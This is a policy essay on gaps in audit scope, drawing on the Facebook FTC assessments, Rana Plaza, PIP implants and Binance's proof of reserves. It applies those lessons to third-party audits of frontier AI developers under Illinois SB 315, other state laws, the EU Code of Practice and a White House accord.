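Inspectors of financial auditors have a similar limit. The PCAOB's inspectors read an accounting firm's working papers for a selection of its audits. They can find that an auditor accepted a manager's word about a large debt or took too small a sample. These are mostly failures of procedure. Focusing on procedure is less of a weakness in a financial audit, because the law and accounting standards already determine what a company's accounts must contain, so a company can't ask its auditor to ignore its debts. In an audit of safety commitments, the firm can often ask the auditor to leave some commitments out. An inspector who uses the same methods there might confirm that the auditor tested 44 commitments well without asking about the other twelve.

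Inspectors can check an audit's scope if they set out to do so. The NRC Office of the Inspector General did this when it asked project managers where their lists of commitments came from, and when it compared the dates of a sample with the date of the previous audit. Neither check required much knowledge of nuclear engineering, and the second revealed a missing year. But because the Inspector General's team had no complete list either, it couldn't say how many commitments the audits had missed.

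With little extra work, an accreditation assessor could also take ten promises from the firm's website, product manuals and recent interviews before opening the auditor's file, and then look for each one in the audit programme. If a promise is missing, the assessor could check whether the auditor disclosed this in the report. Some omissions would be proper, since an ISO 9001 auditor isn't there to check every advertisement. The assessor could still object if the firm was using its certificate to suggest that someone had checked the omitted promises.

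## Cases in which the audit left out a declared commitment

Real audits have left out promises at least as important as the battery maker's promise to report fires. In the four cases below, a company or a group of buyers made a public commitment and an outside firm checked only part of it. The incomplete scope doesn't explain everything that went wrong. The breast implant maker PIP committed fraud, and in another case a regulator later judged that some of the firms doing its privacy assessments had not been rigorous enough.

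### Facebook's privacy promises

Facebook used to tell its users that they could "control who can see" their profiles. A user could choose to show her birthday and hometown to "Only Friends", for example. But if one of those friends used a quiz app, the app could read her birthday and hometown too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, called this deceptive, and in July 2012 it issued an order that Facebook had agreed to. Four parts of the order, which is in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, set out what Facebook had to do:

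- **Part I:** make no false statements about privacy, including about how it checks the protections that outside companies provide
- **Part II:** get users' consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allow
- **Part III:** make sure that outsiders can't get information from its servers more than thirty days after a user deletes it
- **Part IV:** run a privacy programme that identifies risks, sets up controls and tests them regularly

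Part V of the FTC's order required Facebook to hire an outside professional to assess its compliance with Part IV only, first after 180 days and then every two years for twenty years. The assessor could meet the FTC's requirements without checking whether Facebook's statements to users were true, or whether outsiders could still see photos that users had deleted a month earlier. The order also applied Parts I to III to anything Facebook did through a subsidiary, but didn't extend Part IV to subsidiaries.

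Officials described a broader review to the public. In a letter to a member of the public, the FTC (2012) wrote that Facebook would have to obtain "privacy audits". David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that auditors would "make sure they are actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy".

Facebook hired PwC, which assessed the company's privacy programme in 2013, 2015 and 2017. For the 2015 assessment, Facebook defined the programme by nine "assertions" with 61 supporting controls, as Facebook (2015) explained to the FTC. PwC tested the controls, so it was checking a list that Facebook had written. Its 2017 opinion was that the controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' privacy, "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared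 Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

Megan Gray, who had previously worked at the FTC, examined the published versions of the Facebook and Google assessments in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018). She found no sign that the assessors had listed the companies' privacy promises or checked any beyond the official privacy policy, although senior executives often made specific ones. She also found no sign that the assessors had traced where users' data went. The Google assessment covered seven very general points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. Gray quotes a security expert who said that, in a similar kind of certification, the company being assessed sets its own standard.

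Facebook could also change which controls PwC tested. PwC had found little evidence that Facebook checked whether phone makers respected users' privacy settings in the Facebook apps they built. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, Facebook then replaced this control with one that only required the phone makers to agree to its data use policy. PwC tested the new control in the next two assessments and found no exceptions. A coverage matrix would have shown a passed test both times, even though nobody was testing whether the phone makers followed the policy.

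The audit also left out some companies that Facebook had bought. The FTC asked about them in June 2015 and again two years later. PwC replied to the first letter that it had excluded affiliates operating independently, because the order required a privacy programme only for Facebook itself. It did test Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them. In 2015 Facebook also added a control for assessing the risks of acquisitions.

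By then, a much larger problem had developed with an app called "thisisyourdigitallife". Its developer had collected information about the app's users and their friends and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The privacy group EPIC (2018) put the number of people affected at 87 million. Facebook learned of the sale in 2015, according to Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018), and PwC's favourable 2017 opinion covered February 2015 to February 2017. According to AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018), it isn't clear from the published report whether Facebook told PwC about the sale.

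PwC's work has a reasonable defence. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that the first assessment took fifteen weeks at its headquarters and more than 65 meetings, and that it identified areas for improvement. PwC's criticism of the phone-maker control shows that it didn't approve everything. The order let the assessor use any procedures generally accepted in the profession, and Gray concedes that those procedures allowed a custom list of controls. She had read only redacted reports, so PwC may have covered more than she could see.

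Still, the order's narrow scope doesn't excuse the assessment for missing Cambridge Analytica. Part IV required Facebook to identify and control the risk that someone would use people's information without permission, and an app developer selling that information is an obvious example. If PwC knew about the sale, its testing or judgement failed, and if it didn't, Facebook may have withheld something important. In a 2019 letter quoted in Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019), FTC chairman Joe Simons wrote that the agency had "effectively removed" assessors who had been "insufficiently rigorous", in this case and in others.

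In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, without admitting or denying most of the allegations. The settlement, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), also set stricter terms for assessors:

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | Privacy programme | Each part of a more detailed privacy programme |
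| Companies | Facebook | Facebook and WhatsApp |
| Evidence | Procedures generally accepted in the profession | The same, but findings can't rest mainly on management's assertions, and the assessor must explain why the evidence is sufficient |
| Weaknesses | No duty to identify them | The assessor must identify any gaps or weaknesses |
| What Facebook must tell the assessor | Not specified | All material facts, and any confirmed misuse by an outside party of 500 or more users' information |
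| Reports to the FTC | The initial one, and later ones on request | Every one |

Under these terms, Facebook would have had thirty days after confirming an incident like Cambridge Analytica to report it to its assessor and the FTC. The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first new assessment and organized its findings around gaps and weaknesses. It stated that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions. Michel Protti, one of Facebook's own privacy chiefs, claimed in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the settlement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy.

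The new assessments are more demanding, but they still cover only the privacy programme, and the ban on false statements about privacy is in another part of the order. An assessor could follow either the old order or the new one exactly and never check whether what Facebook told its users was true. This is a large omission. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three breaches of the old order that the government alleged in its 2019 complaint. Two were false statements about how far users could control their data and what outside companies could see, and only the third concerned the privacy programme.

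### The building at Rana Plaza

Many European clothing companies bought from suppliers under the shared code of conduct of an association called the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI). The code covered safety at work and matters such as child labour and working hours. According to The Daily Star's *Questions over German inspector's certification for Rana Plaza factory*, one BSCI member had the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland audit a Bangladeshi supplier, Phantom Apparel. Phantom Apparel made clothes in Rana Plaza, a building on the outskirts of Dhaka that housed several factories.

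TÜV Rheinland's Indian affiliate carried out a "social audit" of the factory in June 2012. Social auditors check how a factory treats its workers, looking at things like pay records, workers' ages and fire exits. They aren't structural engineers, and the audit didn't assess whether the building could stand. In *Bangladesh* (2018), TÜV Rheinland stressed that it had audited only one floor, which isn't enough to tell how much weight the columns below can carry.

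On 23 April 2013 cracks appeared in the building. Managers told the workers to come in the next day anyway, and the building collapsed with thousands of people inside. OECD Watch, which tracks complaints against multinational companies, puts the death toll at 1,138. The owner had added storeys without proper permission, and the upper floors held heavy generators.

Human rights groups complained to BSCI in 2015. In May 2016 the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, several other organizations and five individuals also complained to the German government's contact point for the OECD guidelines, which set voluntary standards for multinational companies. They argued that the audit had fallen short of those standards, according to the OECD's summary, *TÜV Rheinland and European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights*.

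According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Textile industry certificates more for show than safety*, TÜV Rheinland failed to address building safety and flaws in the construction. If the contract asked only for a social audit, this was mainly a problem of scope. But the groups that complained also accused the auditors of overlooking child labour and other violations of workers' rights. A social audit covers those matters, so if the accusation is correct, the auditors did their work badly.

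OECD Watch also reports an allegation that is harder to classify. The complainants said the audit report described the building's construction quality as good. If so, the auditors judged something they had no means of testing. A buyer who read that description would have been worse off than one who read nothing about the building, because they would have had reason to think someone had checked it.

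The German contact point issued its final statement in June 2018. TÜV Rheinland announced that it had been exonerated because the statement ruled out joint responsibility for the disaster. The complainants, in ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018), emphasized the statement's recommendations. The statement called for auditors, buyers, factories and unions to discuss the transparency of audit reports and whether factory owners should pay for their own audits, and it advised auditors to involve workers' representatives more. Both accounts can be accurate, since an auditor may not be responsible for a collapse even if the audit system needs reform. According to ECCHR's *More for show than safety*, BSCI conceded that the liability of auditing firms and the sanctions against them needed clarifying.

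The most direct remedy was the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which clothing brands and trade unions signed in May 2013 and which legally bound the brands. It sent engineers to check the structure, wiring and fire safety of the brands' supplier factories, and it published the results. By October 2014 the engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 safety problems, an average of over 70 per factory. These results don't show how many of the problems a better social audit would have found.

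The Accord also covered less than the code of conduct. Its inspectors looked for weak columns and blocked exits, so a factory could pass while underpaying its workers. Buyers therefore needed both kinds of audit, and someone had to check that together they covered everything in the code.

### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) declared that its breast implants met European safety requirements. Its approved design used medical-grade silicone, and the implants carried the CE mark, which allowed PIP to sell them across the EU. To get the mark, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body (a private organization that a government has authorized to assess products), and it chose TÜV Rheinland.

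The certificate covered PIP's quality system, meaning the procedures the company used to design, make and check its implants. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design file and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It didn't test finished implants or look at PIP's purchase records. The European directive said that a notified body "may" make unannounced visits, so TÜV Rheinland broke no explicit rule by making none.

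In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP had hidden this from the inspectors, and a French court convicted its founder of fraud in 2013. By then the company was insolvent, so women sought compensation from the certifier.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the directive required of a notified body.

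In February 2017, the EU court ruled in case C-219/15 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, according to a summary by European Sources Online (2017). But if the notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. It could therefore leave the silicone out of its tests until it had such evidence.

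The barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court recognized protecting patients as a purpose of the notified body's work, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages. Some news reports made the ruling sound more decisive. For example, DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reported that TÜV Rheinland was "not responsible" for the health risks.

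French and German courts had already disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had ruled by then found no liability, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. A French appeal court reversed the Toulon judgment in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

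The audit's scope and PIP's fraud worked together. PIP could use the wrong silicone for years partly because it knew when the inspectors were coming and what they would look at. Given the French rulings, poor auditing may have been a third cause. The directive allowed TÜV Rheinland to do more than it did, and a careful auditor might have found reasons to do so.

The EU has since closed much of the gap. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits. The EU's medical device regulation of 2017 made these visits compulsory at least once every five years, and the notified body usually has to test a sample of devices during the visit. Manufacturers can no longer rely on having time to hide problems before every inspection. However, a company that started using bad silicone the day after an unannounced visit could go almost five years without another, though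 the routine audits in between might still reveal the problem.

### Binance's reserves

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers of other exchanges worried about their own money. Binance, the largest exchange, told customers that for every coin they had deposited, it held at least one of the same kind. The Deep Dive reported that on 25 November Binance published its own figures, which showed a reserve ratio of 101%.

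Binance then hired the South African branch of the accounting firm Mazars to perform agreed-upon procedures, which don't lead to an opinion. Mazars' *Proof of Reserve (“POR”) Report* (2022) was clearly limited to bitcoin and two "wrapped" versions of it (tokens that represent bitcoin on other blockchains) at a single moment, one second before midnight on 22 November 2022. It left out every other cryptocurrency that customers held. Mazars also stated that no independence requirements applied to the work.

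Mazars compared the bitcoin that Binance controlled with the bitcoin it owed. It found about 582,486 bitcoin in the wallets, while customers were owed about 597,602:

582,486 / 597,602 ≈ 97%

Binance had therefore fallen short by about 15,116 bitcoin on this measure. But it had also lent about 21,860 bitcoin to customers. If those loans are subtracted from what it owed, the ratio rises:

582,486 / (597,602 − 21,860) ≈ 101%

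The higher figure, 101%, is reasonable only if the borrowers can repay their loans or have pledged enough collateral. They had pledged other assets, but these were outside the scope. Mazars got a list of them from Binance's management but didn't report checking that they existed.

Mazars also tested the wallets within the scope in different ways. For some, it told Binance to move a specific amount at a specific time and watched for the transfer, which is good evidence that Binance controlled the wallet. For certain busy wallets, it only checked that two public websites had labelled them as Binance's. Mazars noted that these labels don't show who holds the keys.

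Mazars took more care over the amount that Binance owed. It watched staff extract the balances from the database and provided a tool that let customers check that Binance had counted their accounts. If enough customers used the tool, they could discover missing accounts that Mazars couldn't have found from Binance's list, but the check covered only their bitcoin.

The report appeared on 7 December. Critics called it incomplete, and one accounting professor called it "worthless", according to Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023). "Worthless" seems too harsh, because the report provided evidence that Binance controlled a very large amount of bitcoin. However, it couldn't show that Binance had kept its promise about all assets.

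By 16 December, Mazars had stopped working for cryptocurrency companies and the report was gone from its website (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Auditing firm cuts ties with crypto clients*). Mazars said the public didn't understand how limited the reports were, and that they were not "an assurance or an audit opinion" (quoted in NPR, 2022). Mazars had written much the same in the report itself, so the withdrawal didn't correct an error. It also made the report harder to find for anyone who wanted to check its scope.

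Binance didn't collapse, and the gap in the scope is not evidence that the other coins were missing. The company kept publishing its own reserve figures for bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. In February 2023 it said a full audit of its balance sheet would take longer, and blamed the limitations of the accounting industry. Some accounting firms may well have lacked the expertise or willingness to do such work, but customers still had no independent opinion on Binance's promise to them.

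### Which step would have found each gap?

A reader could have found the gap in Facebook's assessments as early as 2012 by listing each duty in the order and each promise on Facebook's privacy pages, then checking them against Part V, which required an assessment of only the privacy programme. Tracing each promise to one of PwC's tests would have been harder, because the public versions of the reports were heavily redacted. Neither step would have revealed the sale to Cambridge Analytica, because the risk of such a sale was already within the assessments' scope.

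For Rana Plaza, a reader would have had to split the promise of a safe workplace into parts before tracing it. A single "safety" row in the matrix might have looked covered, since social auditors check fire exits, but a separate row for the building's structure would have been empty. The clothing companies could then have asked whether a structural failure could kill people, and sent an engineer. The matrix alone wouldn't have revealed that the columns were too weak. It also couldn't have shown whether the auditors overlooked child labour, because that row would have contained a test.

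Tracing PIP's promise to use medical-grade silicone would have revealed the gap in its audit. The review of procedures and the announced visits would have filled only the "design" part of the row. To test whether PIP kept the promise, an auditor could have analysed implants from a hospital's stock, or compared the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold. Finding the gap would not have proved the fraud, and even an added test might have missed it. If PIP had known the date and chosen the sample, it could have handed over a few good implants.

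The second paragraph of Mazars' letter on Binance limits the work to bitcoin, so a customer who held a different coin could tell just by reading the report that Mazars hadn't checked hers. The report didn't show whether Binance had her coins, or whether the bitcoin was still there on 23 November.

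## What audits of frontier AI developers must cover

The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy programme, but not its statements to users. Lawmakers are now writing similar clauses for frontier AI developers. Illinois has passed a law that requires an outside audit, and California and New York have passed similar laws without that requirement. Six large technology companies have also promised the White House that they will bring in auditors. A reader using a register of a company's published commitments needs to know which of them the auditor must check under each rule or promise.

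### The Illinois audit

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, although the Trump administration opposed any state law regulating AI developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models.

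The audit applies to "large frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with such a model but revenue of $400 million must publish some basic information about it, but doesn't need a safety framework or an auditor.

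From January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including:

- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- which safeguards it applies
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it manages the risks of models that it uses only internally

The company must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

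The duty to follow the framework widens the audit the most. A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so the auditor has to check the promises in it. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test its best model for hacking skills every three months. The auditor needs to find out whether the company did so, even though the Act doesn't set that interval.

The law defines a framework narrowly, though, as a company's protocols for managing "catastrophic risks". These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A promise about teenagers who use a chatbot falls outside this definition, so an auditor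 could ignore it.

A company could also publish a framework of modest promises to satisfy the law and keep its more ambitious safety promises in another document. The state might argue that the two documents together form the framework, but the Act doesn't settle this. The reader should list the promises in both and check which document the auditor used.

### Three readings of one clause

Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations, which would include reporting serious incidents to the state on time. DLA Piper says the audit covers only the section on safety frameworks. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes an audit of compliance with the developer's own framework. On the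 narrowest of these readings, the auditor wouldn't have to check whether the company had misled the public.

The statute supports DLA Piper's reading. It requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, and repeats "this Section" when it lists what the auditor's report must contain. Section 10 uses "this Act" when it means the whole law, such as when it gives the auditor unredacted copies of everything the company publishes under the Act. The narrower wording therefore looks deliberate.

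| Duty | Section | Must the auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | 10 | Yes |
| Review the framework yearly and justify material changes | 10 | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | 10 | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 10 | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | 10 | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 15 | Only if the framework promises it |
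| File a yearly disclosure statement | 18 | No |
| Protect whistleblowers and give them an anonymous channel | 20 | Only if the framework promises it |

Section 17 of the Act gives Skadden's reading some support. It lets a company follow equivalent federal rules instead of the Illinois ones. To qualify, the federal rules must require audits of both the company's risk assessments and its incident reporting. The drafters may have assumed that Illinois auditors would look at incident reports too. But a condition for replacing the Illinois audit doesn't expand what that audit must cover.

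A company's framework can extend the audit to some duties it would otherwise not cover. The framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights. If the company commits in its framework to reporting every incident within 72 hours, a late report violates both the framework and section 15, and the auditor has to address it. The auditor does not have to check whether the company met the deadline if the framework says only that it will "respond appropriately".

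The ban on false statements makes the Illinois audit broader than Facebook's assessments were. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about whether it follows its framework. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so an auditor who checks all of section 10 also needs to read the company's press releases, blog posts and interviews.

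A broken promise isn't always a false statement. Suppose a chief executive says in March, "We will double our security team by December", and means it. If the company then hires nobody, her statement probably wasn't false when she made it, and the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But if she says in December that the team has doubled, the auditor can check her claim against the staff list.

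### What the Illinois report will contain

The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. A coverage matrix is hard to fill in without writing down exact wording and dates, so the auditor should agree on the rules for notes before starting. The Act doesn't mention interviews or direct tests of the model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a company that preferred to hand over only documents would have some grounds to resist.

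The auditor needs experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10. It must describe any material deviations, give the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and explain the methods and kinds of information the auditor used. DLA Piper points out that the Act doesn't define "internal controls", and it doesn't define "substantially complied" either.

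Suppose a framework contains 45 commitments. The auditor finds that the company kept 40 and broke two, and never tests the other three. If the auditor considers the two breaches minor, the report can say that the company substantially complied and omit them. The Illinois Act also doesn't require the report to name the three untested commitments. The EU's audits of online platforms are stricter because they must include a conclusion or an explanation for every item. An Illinois auditor can still include a coverage matrix, since the Act sets only the report's minimum contents.

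The Act doesn't specify a level of assurance or what period an audit must cover. The duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so a report finished early in 2028 might cover only a few weeks of conduct under the Act. After that, the company has to hire an auditor each year, but there can be gaps between the audit periods. Comparing the dates of successive reports is worthwhile because one NRC project manager's audit missed an entire year of commitments.

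Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company decides what to redact, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. These are good reasons to hide the details of a security test, but they would seldom justify hiding which commitments the auditor tested, because the company has already published them.

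DLA Piper also notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. But the Act exempts any unredacted reports held by state officials from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. Officials who don't obtain the unredacted report will have to judge the audit from the same redacted version as everyone else.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's text covers a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier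 AI framework", without the word "substantially". The Attorney General could therefore sue over a breach that the auditor considered minor, though the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

### California, New York and the European Union

Illinois, California and New York use the same basic template for their frontier AI safety laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

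Neither California's nor New York's law requires an outside audit, so a company subject only to those laws could publish a framework with 45 commitments and never have an outsider check any of them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes both laws, along with parts of the EU's AI Act, as generally requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois adds independent verification.

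The two laws still matter to someone with a register, because they turn voluntary promises into legal duties. If an employee reveals that a company skipped a test its framework required, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The Illinois audits may also help the other two states, because many companies will probably publish one framework for all three, and each company must post its redacted audit report on its website. If that report describes a material deviation, officials in California and New York will have reason to ask whether the company broke their laws too.

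California's legislature took up two bills on outside verification of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California laws signed in October 2026 create a validation process for AI auditors. Validation may help a company find a competent auditor, but it doesn't determine which promises the auditor examines.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write and follow a safety framework and, with exceptions, to have outside evaluators test some of their riskiest models. An evaluator might establish that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon but not check whether the company followed its own release procedure. The company itself reviews whether it has followed its framework. A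 signatory's promises under the code are therefore subject to less outside auditing than an online platform's voluntary commitments under the Digital Services Act.

The US Congress may eventually decide what audits must cover nationwide. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organizations that audit large developers. Crowell & Moring mention another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. If Congress passed an audit law and Illinois accepted it as equivalent, companies could follow it instead of the Illinois law. Under Section 17, the federal audits would need to cover only risk assessments and incident reporting, so a company's audit could leave out its promises about protecting model weights.

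### The White House accord

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to set up internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

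The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clause on auditors, who are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company designs the controls and decides what it intends them to do. Suppose a company's website promises that its model will refuse every request for help with a cyberattack, but the engineers designed the filter to block nine in ten. If the filter does that, the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended.

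The clause also leaves out promises that don't depend on the company's controls or monitoring, such as a promise to publish test results within thirty days or to consult outside experts before each release.

The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. But it commits the companies to meeting regularly to agree on standards, which could one day include a rule on what audits must cover. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the companies didn't promise to publish the report, so outsiders may learn that an audit took place but not what it covered.

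Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, that the accord also doesn't establish who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In one of her examples, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, and customers take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

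Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment, as the article discloses. Her firm would probably gain if companies had to use accredited assessors, which is a reason for caution about that part of her argument. Her complaint about missing definitions is correct and easy to check against the text. She also wants reports to state clearly what the assessor examined and excluded. That would help readers find the gaps, but a company could still choose a narrow scope as long as it disclosed it.

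The table compares the rules by what they add to an audit's scope:

| Rule | Status | Published commitments that an outsider must check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Those in the safety framework, plus the truth of public statements about catastrophic risk |
| California, SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | None |
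| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | None in general, though outsiders test some models |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only those that depend on the company's own controls and monitoring |

The accord is itself a published commitment, so each signatory's register needs to list the commitments in it, including the promise to hire an outside auditor. The Illinois auditor wouldn't have to check those commitments unless the company copied them into its framework. The signatories wrote that turning the accord's steps into law over time may make sense.

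### Promises that none of these rules reach

Suppose an AI developer's register contains 80 commitments. The company made 45 of them in its safety framework, 12 in reports on individual models, 9 in blog posts and interviews, 6 in agreements with governments, and 8 in customer contracts and product pages. An Illinois auditor has to check the 45 in the framework. For most of the other 35, the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check compliance.

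An audit can miss promises that a developer makes in its reports on individual models. Illinois requires a large developer to publish a report with each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. The auditor has to check that the report exists and contains what the law requires. But if the company adds, "We will repeat these tests every month and publish the results", it has made a new promise. Unless the framework also contains that promise, the auditor can confirm that the report was complete on the day of release without checking whether the company ran the monthly tests.

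A promise in a blog post has even less protection. A company might announce, for example, that it will spend a tenth of its computing power on safety research. If it later claims to have done so, the claim may count as a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which would give the Illinois auditor a reason to check it. If the company stops mentioning the promise, there may be no false statement to find.

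Agreements with governments are even harder to check, because the public may not know what a company agreed to. According to EY, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made voluntary agreements in May 2026 with several leading developers, which promised to give it access to new models before release. A reader can add that promise to the register, but can't tell from the announcement how many days' access the government gets or whether a company may release a model before the tests are finished.

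The terms of the White House's new framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models may stay secret. In August the White House declined to comment on whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Confidentiality may be reasonable if the terms reveal how the government tests for dangerous capabilities, but the government could at least confirm each year which companies had given it the access they promised.

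These rules also don't cover promises about quality, since a chatbot that gives wrong tax advice or loses a customer's files isn't a catastrophic risk. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate may cover some of those promises, so a company may need several audits, and it should keep one matrix for all of them. Otherwise, each auditor might assume that another has checked the promise to delete old conversations, and that promise could go untested for years.

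### Does auditing promises reward companies for promising less?

Suppose a developer has a 95% chance of keeping each of its 45 framework commitments in a given year, and that keeping one doesn't affect its chances of keeping another. Its chance of keeping all of them is 0.95^45, or about 10%. If it deletes 30 commitments and behaves as before, its chance of keeping the remaining 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so it is far more likely to receive a report with no violations even though it is no safer.

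The company could move the 30 promises to a blog post without abandoning them. Its customers would still see them, but the Illinois auditor wouldn't have to test them. The register would still have 80 rows, but the audit would cover only 15 of them, or 19%. The company could also keep all 45 promises and change "will" to "may" in the difficult ones.

A serious objection to auditing a company against its own promises is that a demanding framework gives the auditor more chances to find a breach and the Attorney General more chances to seek a penalty, while a competitor with a short, vague framework avoids both. The Illinois standard of substantial compliance reduces the problem a little, because a late form won't necessarily spoil a company's audit report, but the penalty clause has no such allowance.

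Companies can remove major commitments from their safety frameworks. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would carry on and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

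A pause by one company doesn't stop the others, and a company that falls behind may lose its influence on how the industry handles risk. But a promise to pause is most useful when competitors are pressing ahead, because that is when a company is most tempted to take risks. Someone who trusted Anthropic because of its old pledge to pause lost a protection they may have thought was unconditional.

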